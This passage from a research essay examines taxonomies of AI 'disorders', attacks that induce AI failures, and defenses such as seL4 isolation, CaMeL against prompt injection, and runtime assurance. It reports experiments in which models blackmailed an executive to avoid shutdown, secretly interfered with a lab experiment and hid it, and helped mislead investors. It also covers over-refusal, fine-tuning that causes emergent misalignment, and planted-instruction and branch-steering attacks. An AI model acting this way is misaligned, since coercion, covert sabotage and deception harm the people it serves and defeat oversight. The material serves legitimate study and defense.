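*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, August 2025) describes 32 disorders of advanced AI, providing the catalogue that Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy had called for. Watson and Hessami began with known failures from the research literature and collected public reports of odd AI behaviour, including laboratories' technical reports, journalism and users' posts. They then looked for recurring patterns and organised them like a psychiatric manual. To qualify, a disorder had to be persistent and patterned, significantly harm the machine's function or its alignment with human goals, and have a plausible cause specific to AI.

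They define a *synthetic pathology* as a persistent, maladaptive deviation from normal or intended operation that significantly impairs a system's function, reliability or alignment. The definition excludes isolated errors and simple bugs. The disorders fall into seven groups.

| Group | What fails | Disorders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Acquiring and using information | 5 | Treating fiction as fact |
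| Cognitive | Reasoning | 7 | Pursuing goals that nobody requested |
| Alignment | Following human intent and ethics | 2 | Putting a user's comfort before accuracy |
| Ontological | Representing itself | 7 | Inventing a childhood |
| Tool and interface | Turning its output into actions | 2 | Losing the context when it uses a tool |
| Memetic | Filtering out harmful ideas | 3 | Reinforcing a user's delusion |
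| Revaluation | Keeping its original values | 6 | Changing a goal's meaning but not its name |

Many of the disorders have elaborate names in English and Latin, but the behaviour is often familiar. A machine with *synthetic confabulation* produces fluent, confident falsehoods, as when ChatGPT gave a lawyer citations of court cases that did not exist. One with *obsessive-computational disorder* keeps repeating steps that no longer help. Early users of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model work unattended, reported in 2023 that it repeated redundant tasks and ran up bills without producing anything useful. In *hypertrophic superego syndrome*, a model is so cautious that it refuses harmless requests. In *contagious misalignment syndrome*, misbehaviour spreads rapidly between connected machines. Watson and Hessami illustrate it with an experiment in which a planted text copied itself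 from one email assistant to another. The cheating that spread among Vaid's programming agents might also qualify.

They insist that the framework is "analogical, not literal". They see no evidence so far that a machine can be mentally ill as a person can, and they define the disorders by behaviour, not inner experience. This answers the objection about suffering as far as the definitions go, but names such as "existential anxiety", used for a chatbot that produces text about fearing shutdown, make this distinction easy to forget.

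### How well do people agree on the diagnoses?

A diagnosis is of little use if two people who look at the same machine give different ones. Watson and Hessami therefore invited colleagues to take part in a small test, and 12 did. Three called themselves experts on AI, six were in between and three were novices. Each read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose the best diagnosis from three options. On average, participants picked the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. For one pair of experts, Watson and Hessami also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

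$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if they had guessed. Kappa was 0.70, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. If guessing would have produced agreement on a third of the cases, a kappa of 0.70 means the two experts agreed on 16 of the 20.

The 83.8% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it compares answers with the most popular one, which is only known afterwards. If 12 people chose among three options at random, on average about 48% of their answers would match the most popular one. The kappa avoids this problem but is based on only two people, and three experts could have formed three different pairs.

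The wording also made some cases easy. One description included the words "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the three options was explained as "Lies about its own reasoning process". Participants did not have to choose among all 32 disorders, and they had no option for an ordinary bug or for no disorder. The test therefore shows that people can match a short description to one of three labels. An engineer with only a robot's logs faces a much harder task. Watson and Hessami call the study small and preliminary and want larger ones.

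Agreement would not prove that the disorders exist as distinct conditions. Astrologers can agree on people's star signs without showing that the signs explain anything.

### New names for known bugs

Hallucination, reward hacking and data leaks had names before Watson and Hessami proposed their framework, which they say puts such failures into context. A machine may produce a falsehood because it lacks knowledge, because its reasoning has broken down or because it misrepresents itself. An engineer who could tell these apart would look for a different cause in each case. This would be useful if the diagnosis led to a repair that the old name did not suggest. But the suggested remedy for synthetic confabulation is grounding, which means tying the model's answers to reliable sources, and engineers already use it against hallucination.

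Some of the entries also fit the definition badly. One epistemic disorder, *cross-session context shunting*, covers an incident in March 2023 when some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a fault in the software that stored temporary data. Watson and Hessami attribute the disorder to an "implementation bug" in their table, although their definition excludes simple bugs. The gravest disorder describes a machine that rejects human values and invents its own, but the observed case they list for it is a tax research program that tried to report its findings to the tax authorities through outdated interfaces. They describe these pairings as interpretive and illustrative, but this case has too little in common with the disorder to illustrate it well.

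Later schemes have the same difficulty. *Model Medicine* (2026) gives formal diagnostic criteria for five syndromes, including "deceptive alignment syndrome". AI safety researchers had long used the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well during tests but pursues other goals once deployed. The word "syndrome" adds nothing to that definition, though agreed criteria could help two laboratories tell whether they are seeing the same problem.

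### Borrowing a disputed manual

Psychiatrists disagree about the categories that these schemes imitate. Since 1980, the DSM has mostly defined disorders by their symptoms, because experts could not agree on the causes. This helped different doctors give the same patient the same diagnosis. But many disorders often occur together, and many drugs help with several of them, so critics doubt that each category is a separate condition. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), the first criticism listed by a committee planning the manual's future is that the DSM takes no position on what causes disorders.

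Engineers can open a machine, copy it and run it again, so they have less excuse for classifying its failures by symptoms alone. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a format for case reports on AI models, therefore sorts disorders by cause. Jeong's example is two models that both make things up, one because it learned errors from its training data and the other because its instructions push it to answer even when it has no good answer. The first needs better data or retraining, and the second needs new instructions. The scheme is still mostly a proposal. By Jeong's own grading, only one of its 20 cases reaches the level of a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them.

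The cause of a failure matters even more when someone may have attacked the machine. Watson and Hessami classify failures by behaviour, so a chatbot that turns hostile can get the same diagnosis whether an attacker planted a backdoor during training or its developer trained it badly.

### From a resemblance to a shared cause

The most demanding objection is to inferring a similar process from similar behaviour. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sets out what a study would need to show before a machine's state could count as evidence about a human disorder. The researcher has to compare the machine with an identical copy that did not go through the same history, rule out other explanations, and show that the result matches one theory of the human disorder where rival theories predict something else.

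For language models, the main alternative explanation is that the training text describes anxious people and how they answer questionnaires, so a model can give an anxious person's answers by continuing the text. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies, 31 of which applied psychiatric terms to a machine. No study of a machine trained on text had ruled out this explanation with a test. Three studies had compared rival theories of a disorder, none of them conclusively. This objection doesn't apply to the Snake player, because it was not trained on any text about addiction.

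Research on animals shows why the last requirement matters. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. Many of the dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists explained this "learned helplessness" by saying that the animals had learned that nothing they did made a difference. But passivity could also be the natural response to prolonged shocks, a response that animals learn to suppress when they have control. Both theories predict the same behaviour in these experiments, so more observation could not show which was correct.

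As Schulz and Scheuber recount, the breakthrough came from an experiment on rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. Researchers temporarily silenced a region at the front of the brain that suppresses passivity, according to the second theory. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but in a new task the next day they gave up as readily as rats that had no control over their shocks. From this and later studies, Maier and Seligman concluded that animals are passive by default and learn control.

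This objection counts against borrowing treatments, but not against the modest use of the analogy as a vocabulary or a source of ideas about where to look for faults. Suppose a warehouse robot stops attempting deliveries after a run of failures. If it has learned through training that trying is useless, a series of successful deliveries might restore it. If its controller simply stops it whenever confidence falls below a threshold, those successes may change nothing, and an engineer has to change the threshold. The label "helpless" fits the robot in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to choose the repair.

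## Can an attack cause a psychological failure?

Atkinson suggested that attackers could cause psychological faults in a machine by creating the right conditions, but he did not test the idea. Researchers have since deliberately caused several such faults in language models, making them choose harmful acts when goals conflict, give up correct answers and waste computing time. They have also caused a fault that Atkinson did not list, a lasting change of character. Most of these experiments used simulations or test questions, and the researchers often controlled more of a model's instructions or training than an outsider could.

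### Goal conflict

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managed the company's email and learned from it that the company was about to replace the model and that an executive was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called this *agentic misalignment*: a model working as an agent pursues a motive of its own against the wishes of the people it works for. Blackmail rates reached 96%, according to Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*. An order not to endanger people reduced the blackmail but did not stop it, as Hryszko (2026) recounts in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*

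A high rate of harmful behaviour in one scenario is weak evidence that a conflict of goals caused it. Researchers often see no harmful acts at first and rewrite the scenario until they do. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can mislead. If researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat contributed nothing, because almost any change moves the scenario away from the version they tuned.

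Their team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore varied 12 features independently across 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They looked for unsanctioned acts, in which a model broke rules or went against people's intentions, and estimated the effect of each feature with the formula

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\,b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{12}}.$$

Here $P$ is the chance of an unsanctioned act, $b$ is a starting level for each model and workplace, and each $c$ is the effect of one feature. A feature with $e^{c} = 2$ doubles the odds, which raises a 1% rate to about 2%, or a 33% rate to 50%.

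When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly changed the rate of unsanctioned acts, it raised the rate in 92% of cases. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict. Threats to the model had a less consistent effect, and whether the act would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the models choose acts by calculating their consequences. Features with no strategic meaning, such as the wording of general instructions or the amount of irrelevant text, explained about as much of the behaviour as strategic features did.

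This is better evidence that goal conflict can change what a model does than the blackmail rates are, but many of the acts were mild. In one workplace, recent Claude models did not send an email the user had requested, and often asked for clarification instead. Järviniemi and colleagues think a conscientious assistant might do the same. The researchers also wrote the models' instructions themselves. An attacker who can only send emails could create some of the same conditions, such as by falsely reporting a planned replacement, but these experiments did not test how much effect that would have.

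### The blackmail scenario in 2026

Hryszko ran a simplified version of the blackmail scenario 3,000 times. The emails, the stated goal and the planned replacement stayed the same, and only one paragraph of the instructions changed. That paragraph contained either neutral facts about the company, a description of the model as a trusted colleague, or a report that staff doubted its reliability. The table shows how often each model used blackmail or other coercion in the main experiment. Each figure is based on 200 runs.

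| Model | Neutral | Trusted | Doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro coerced people often enough for the paragraph to make a measurable difference. Hryszko attributes this to training that rewards a model both for pleasing users and for suspecting them, which makes it swing from flattery to coercion under threat. A simpler explanation is that the model is continuing a story, and trusted colleagues in stories rarely blackmail anyone. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Every version also included a goal conflict, so the experiment shows that the behaviour recurs but not that conflict causes it.

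Anthropic's explanation is closer to the story account. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with few examples of a model using tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text, probably including science fiction. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

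Cooper and Velásquez repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the 48 runs contained a harmful act. But each model had only 12 runs, so one that misbehaved a fifth of the time could still have shown no harmful acts by chance. Some answers also hit a length limit before the model had declined outright.

New scenarios still produce failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. One other model interfered secretly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs, though most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly. The researchers searched for a scenario that would cause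 trouble and tuned it partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against ranking models by these rates. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test.

### Undermined beliefs

Atkinson feared that an attacker could talk a machine out of its beliefs, for example by appealing to authority. The authority may be right, so the machine can't reject the argument on its form alone and has to ask further questions.

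Conversational pressure alone has often made language models abandon correct answers. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues at Salesforce asked ten models questions and then challenged their answers, for instance by asking whether the model was sure. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. The same year, Xu and colleagues took factual questions that a model had answered correctly and argued for a false answer over several turns, using repetition and appeals to logic, authority and emotion. The models changed many of their correct answers. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones.

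A model's answer can change without its belief changing. Human raters tend to prefer agreeable responses, and training on their ratings can teach a model to agree with a user regardless of what its stored information implies. Hryszko cites a study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. A model can write a false drug leaflet on request and still answer correctly when someone else asks about the same drug.

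False information can outlast a conversation if the machine stores it, as happened with the Eiliko robot's altered memory and the simulated household robot's map. These cases come closest to the undermined beliefs that Atkinson had in mind, but neither required anyone to persuade the machine. The first failure came from an unauthorized change to a record and the second from an unchecked observation. Engineers can look for both without a theory of machine belief.

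### Exhausted attention

An attacker can also make a model use much more computing power than its task requires. In 2020 Shumailov and colleagues designed inputs, which they called "sponge examples", that raised the energy consumption of vision and language networks by a factor of 10 to 200.

Reasoning models are more exposed because they write out intermediate steps and can control how many they write. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar and colleagues planted unrelated problems in material that these models would read while answering a question. They tested OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced. The models worked on the planted problems as well as the question, which slowed them by up to 18 times on one set of questions and up to 46 times on another. Their answers still fit the original questions, so a user who read just the answers would have noticed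 only the delay and perhaps a higher bill.

If a warehouse robot relied on such a model to plan its route, an 18-fold slowdown would turn a two-second wait into 36 seconds. The measured slowdown supports Atkinson's claim that an attacker can divert a machine's computing resources. The experiment did not test his prediction that the diversion would also draw attention away from what the machine ought to be doing, because each model had only one real question to answer. A test would give a machine a second duty, such as watching for people, and measure whether it neglects that duty while it works on the planted problem.

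The model reasons at length because it is solving an extra problem that somebody put in its input, where an engineer can find it. The label "obsessive-computational disorder" from *Psychopathia Machinalis* would fit the long reasoning but misidentify its cause, since the model is not stuck in a loop of its own making.

### A changed character

A lasting change of character is harder to trace, because the misbehaviour can appear in subjects unrelated to its cause. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's already trained GPT-4o a short round of extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*.

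*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a comparison condition in which almost identical faulty code was presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code must have mattered. The share of misaligned answers also depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

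In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) repeated the test more broadly. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice, then measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, excluding questions on the training topic. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers. These models barely changed, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misbehaviour.

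They expressed each increase as a share of the room left for it. If $r$ is the rate of misbehaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore counts as 0.5. The average shift across all data sets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may be lost competence. Qwen may have barely shifted simply because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual network design untouched.

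The original results were only partly reproduced. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0% misaligned answers on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, although discrimination increased on the broader test. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original difference between insecure code and the educational version, which presents the code as material for a security course. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

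An outsider who could corrupt a fine-tuning set might therefore cause broad misbehaviour with examples about one subject, at least in a susceptible model. The researchers in these studies chose the whole set, while an outsider would usually supply only part of it. But Clarke and colleagues found in their work on backdoors that clean data does not reliably dilute the harm.

### Patterns inside the model

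While a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that correlate with a character trait, then remove or add a pattern to test whether it causes the related behaviour.

Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious. Any difference in the activations on the answers had to come from the description. Nadaf used these differences to find a few directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activations that represented the contrast between reckless and cautious. Directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, and the directions were present before any harmful training.

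To remove the pattern, one subtracts from the activations $h$ the part that lies along those directions, which form the columns of a matrix $V$:

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h.$$

If the activations were two numbers, (3, 4), and the pattern lay along the first, removing the pattern would give (0, 4) and adding two units of it would give (5, 4).

Nadaf removed the pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the pattern to a model that had received no harmful training raised the share to as much as 45.4%, with larger additions having a greater effect. Random additions of the same size had no effect.

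These comparisons are much stronger evidence about causes than a correlation would be, but all the results come from one model. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have blocked that learning and not just its spread to other behaviour. Adding a pattern produces misbehaviour, but this does not prove that other misbehaviour arises in the same way.

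*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a related test on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adding an activation pattern for honesty, taken from the model before that training, lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. Much of the misalignment remained even though the model's score on a test of honesty rose well above its original level, so the harmful training must have changed more than the model's honesty.

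Character can also shift without any training. Hryszko summarizes work by Lu and colleagues, who compared the activations for 275 characters in three open models and found a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant role. Models moved away from that role in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI, and stayed close to it while coding. Their distance from the role depended mainly on the user's latest message. The shift is therefore more like a passing mood than a disorder, which has to last.

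None of these interventions shows whether a model experiences anything. Suppose a robot had an internal pattern for fear, and strengthening it made the robot keep away from people. A functionalist might count the pattern's influence on the robot's movements as part of what fear is. But strengthening the pattern would have the same effect if it only represented how a frightened character behaves, much as a novelist can write a frightened character without being afraid. This second reading fits Nadaf's method especially well, because the method derives the pattern from descriptions of who is speaking.

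### What the psychological label adds

When a model praises dictators after training on insecure code, a technical explanation is that somebody corrupted its training data. A behavioural explanation is that its persona, the character it presents in its answers, has permanently changed. Both can be true, because the bad data could have changed the persona, which could then affect answers on subjects other than code.

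The broad misbehaviour could be a by-product of training on bad code rather than the effect of a learned persona, since training adjusts many parameters and some of them may also affect unrelated answers. Nadaf tested this by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, which produced more broad misalignment than the by-product explanation could account for. The result fits the persona explanation, because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice on one. However, the first step of training on ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did, so the early push can't be a response to bad character alone.

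A psychological label is useful if raters agree on it, if it predicts behaviour in new settings and if it suggests a repair. Agreement is still unreliable. Language models do most of the rating in this research, and misalignment rates can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different companies and asked about specific behaviours, which is a clearer task than rating "misalignment", but only one person checked the judges' work. The small study behind *Psychopathia Machinalis* doesn't establish reliable agreement either, since its raters had to pick a disorder even for the faulty trading program that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

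The persona label is more useful for prediction than "bad code" because it leads one to expect trouble in other subjects, but it is a poor guide to what kind of trouble. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall misalignment rates, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. For example, one model might deceive people while another discriminates. A more detailed measurement may work better. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before the harmful training could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

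Thinking about character has helped most with repair. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an assistant declined to do harm in scenarios like the test, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, even though in these the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

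An engineer who saw the blackmail as a narrow fault would have trained the model only on examples of declining it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The better repair came from asking what reasons and character the model had learned, and it did not require a diagnosis from a catalogue of disorders. An attack did not cause the blackmail. If somebody had poisoned a company's training data, the company would probably do better to remove that data and return to an earlier copy of the model. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the pattern out of a finished model's parameters, and the misbehaviour survived all of them.

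### Telling an attack from a fault

*Psychopathia Machinalis* calls a helpful machine's turn into its opposite "personality inversion". Watson and Hessami note that a hidden backdoor might appear this way, and one of their test cases is a user who got ChatGPT to play a rule-breaking alter ego. Design decisions can have similar results. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler after the company had loosened its filters. A reader could not tell from the offensive text alone whether it came from a backdoor, a user's manipulation or a design decision.

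If the warehouse robot starts to avoid aisle six, the cause may be a false obstacle that an intruder put on its map, training that gave too much weight to a collision, or a map entry left by a chance reflection. Different records help investigators check different causes.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Everything the machine read, sensed or retrieved from memory | False signals, planted text or a false stored entry |
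| Logins, permissions, settings and software updates | An intruder, or a change made by the operator |
| Earlier copies of the model | When the behaviour began |
| The source of each training example, and any later edits | Where harmful examples came from |
| Repeat runs from the same starting point | Whether the failure is regular or rare |

An engineer could restore the robot's exact state and run it again, then repeat the run without the map entry. If the robot no longer avoids the area, the entry contributed to the behavior, and the engineer may be able to find who or what created it in the access log. If the avoidance continues, the engineer can try earlier copies of the model until one behaves normally, which narrows the search to the training or updates after that copy.

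Repeat runs can mislead if there are too few of them. A failure with a 1% chance per run has about an 82% chance of not occurring in 20 runs ($0.99^{20}$), so 20 clean runs do not show that an outsider caused the original incident. A failure that recurs consistently does not prove an attack either, because a design flaw can also cause the same failure every time.

For a language model, investigators may also want to know whether it made an honest mistake or recognised a conflict and acted anyway. Lynch and colleagues examine the information the model had, its alternatives and its behaviour in similar runs. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors about a payout. In a similar run, it identified the same figure as misleading and refused to send it, so the first run is unlikely to have happened because the model couldn't see the problem. The researchers also read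 the model's written reasoning, but they treat it cautiously because it may not reflect what led to the action.

Even complete records of the machine may not show whether anyone meant harm. If insecure code in a training set changes a model's character, the change will be the same whether a supplier planted the code or failed to check it. Investigators would have to look into the supplier to find out who wrote the examples, who approved them and whether anyone replaced the files before delivery.

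## How can design limit the harm of a failure?

Records help investigators find out why a machine failed. Designers can also limit in advance the harm a failure does, and some of their methods work whether the cause is an intruder, a false signal or the machine's own erratic behaviour.

### Isolation and least privilege

The principle of least privilege is to give each part of a system only the access it needs for its job. The camera software on a warehouse robot, for example, needs to deliver images but doesn't need to command the wheels. Isolation enforces that limit by blocking the camera software from the wheel controller, so an intruder who takes over the camera software can't use it to reach the controller.

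On most computers, the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory and hardware for all other programs and keeps those programs within their limits. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, and a single mistake can let a program escape its limits. A much smaller kernel called seL4 has about 10,000 lines, and its developers wrote a computer-checked proof that the code matches its specification. A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a *capability*, a key that identifies one object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores these keys, so programs can't forge them. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes further proofs that no program can gain more access than the system's policy allows, or read or change data without permission.

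DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. DARPA hired professional testers to attack both aircraft and gave them six weeks with the documentation and source code. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the testers took over the original quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. According to Klein and colleagues, the testers could also have crashed the original helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

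Engineers then rebuilt the software. In the new design, a flight computer steers the aircraft, while a mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera. On the mission computer, the camera software runs on an ordinary copy of Linux, and seL4 confines it to its own compartment. Commands from the ground can reach the flight computer only through a component that checks whether they come from the real operator.

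For the next round, the testers again got the source code and six weeks. They also got root access to the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken into it, and could run any program there. They could not get out of the compartment, disturb the flight or break in from outside. In one test they attacked from inside the compartment while the quadcopter was in the air and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, and the safety pilot never touched the controls, even though it was under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus brought aboard on a USB stick during maintenance.

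Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reported that DARPA later took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference, where visitors also failed to break its protection. This is weaker evidence than the earlier test, in which the attackers had six weeks, the source code and a foothold inside the machine.

The testers could not touch the hardware, which DARPA assumed to be free of faults, and the protection did not cover radio jamming. The seL4 proofs also leave out timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes to do something.

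A more basic gap is that false information can still pass through a permitted connection. The camera compartment had to send out its results, and an intruder inside it could send false ones. Klein and colleagues therefore advise that the mission software check whatever it receives from the camera. If a warehouse robot relied on its camera alone to detect shelves, an intruder in the camera software could make the robot crash into one without leaving the compartment.

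seL4's developers needed about two person-years to design and write the kernel and 11 more to prove it correct. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. Other companies can reuse the result, and Boeing engineers with no training in formal proof did most of the work on the helicopter. But a proof for one type of processor does not automatically cover another. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, did not finish the set covering isolation on 64-bit ARM processors until August 2026.

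Splitting up existing software also takes work, and messages between compartments take time. The first rebuilt quadcopter had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow a GPS route. But the safety pilot in the helicopter noticed no difference in handling. DARPA (2025) reports that the programme's tools have since reached parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries. For example, Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed a first integration of seL4 with its mission software for aircraft.

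### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Least privilege helps less when one program needs both risky input and powerful tools. An agent that answers a company's email has to read messages from strangers and send replies. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design called CaMeL, which lets such an agent read untrusted text without the text determining the agent's actions.

CaMeL uses two language models. The first, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order. Untrusted text goes only to the second, quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the planner's program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a step that breaks a policy, such as sending private data to an outsider.

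Suppose the warehouse manager again asks for a summary of the day's delivery notes. The planner writes a program that opens the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows the result to the manager. If one note contains a request for a calendar entry, the request may appear in the summary, but the program won't create the entry because it has no step that uses the calendar. This protection works even if neither model identifies the request as suspicious.

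In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in teams of agents, where a coordinator passes jobs to specialists for email, banking or travel. They used 97 ordinary tasks, and 949 cases per model in which the agents came across a planted instruction. Each table entry shows the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of ordinary tasks the team completed.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
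|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5%; 91.1% | 0%; 84.4% | 0%; 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%; 86.6% | 0%; 73.2% | 0%; 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1%; 78.4% | 0.5%; 38.1% | 0%; 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6%; 76.3% | 0.4%; 42.3% | 0%; 26.8% |

The completion rates for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because the researchers excluded the ones it refused. With all 97 tasks included, the rates are 69.1%, 53.6% and 52.6%. Newer models have since overtaken all four in the table.

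The few attacks that succeeded in the middle column all passed from one agent to another, so securing each agent individually isn't enough to secure the team. A coordinator had copied text from a website into its instructions to a specialist, and the specialist's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending such text through a separate channel that the specialist's planner can't read.

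CaMeL tends to reduce task completion less for more capable models, probably because they write better plans. On this test, though, it also gave them little benefit. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, and adding Multi-CaMeL lowered its task completion by about 20 percentage points. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, the drop was 8 points for GPT-5.5 and about 20 for Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the 0% for an unprotected GPT-5.5 may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. Their warning is reasonable, because Gray Swan's success rates rose sharply when it trained a stronger attacker. An owner who installs CaMeL mostly gains protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

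Most of the lost tasks fail because the planner must commit to a plan before it sees any data. For example, a delivery note may show that a pallet is frozen, but the program can send the pallet to the cold store only if the planner included a step for frozen goods. An ordinary agent would read the note and adjust its plan.

This is harder still for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because almost anything might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice covers the page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in a test with simple text-based tools. With the protection, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without it.

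Attackers can also exploit the program's branches. Untrusted material can't add a step to the program, but it can influence which planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. For example, a false delivery note could send a pallet of screws to the cold store, or a fake cookie notice on a screen could get the agent to click on an advertisement.

Policies can block some of these actions, but people have to write them. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against a newer design, even when attacks were adapted to it, but its tests assumed an ideal policy for every task. The software that enforces the policies can also have gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's software can lose track of some indirect influences of untrusted data, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that writing the plans in Python makes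 strong guarantees difficult. A simplified version of CaMeL may protect very little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested one on agents that type commands into a computer and found no clear drop in successful attacks, though this result does not apply to CaMeL as a whole.

### Runtime assurance

A warehouse robot can't plan every turn of its wheels before it has seen the aisle. Runtime assurance leaves its complex controller free to react, and a simple trusted component takes over only when the robot nears an unsafe state. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It repeats the following steps many times a second:

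1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses sensor readings to calculate whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe after that command.
3. A switching rule passes the command on if it could, and otherwise gives control to the backup.
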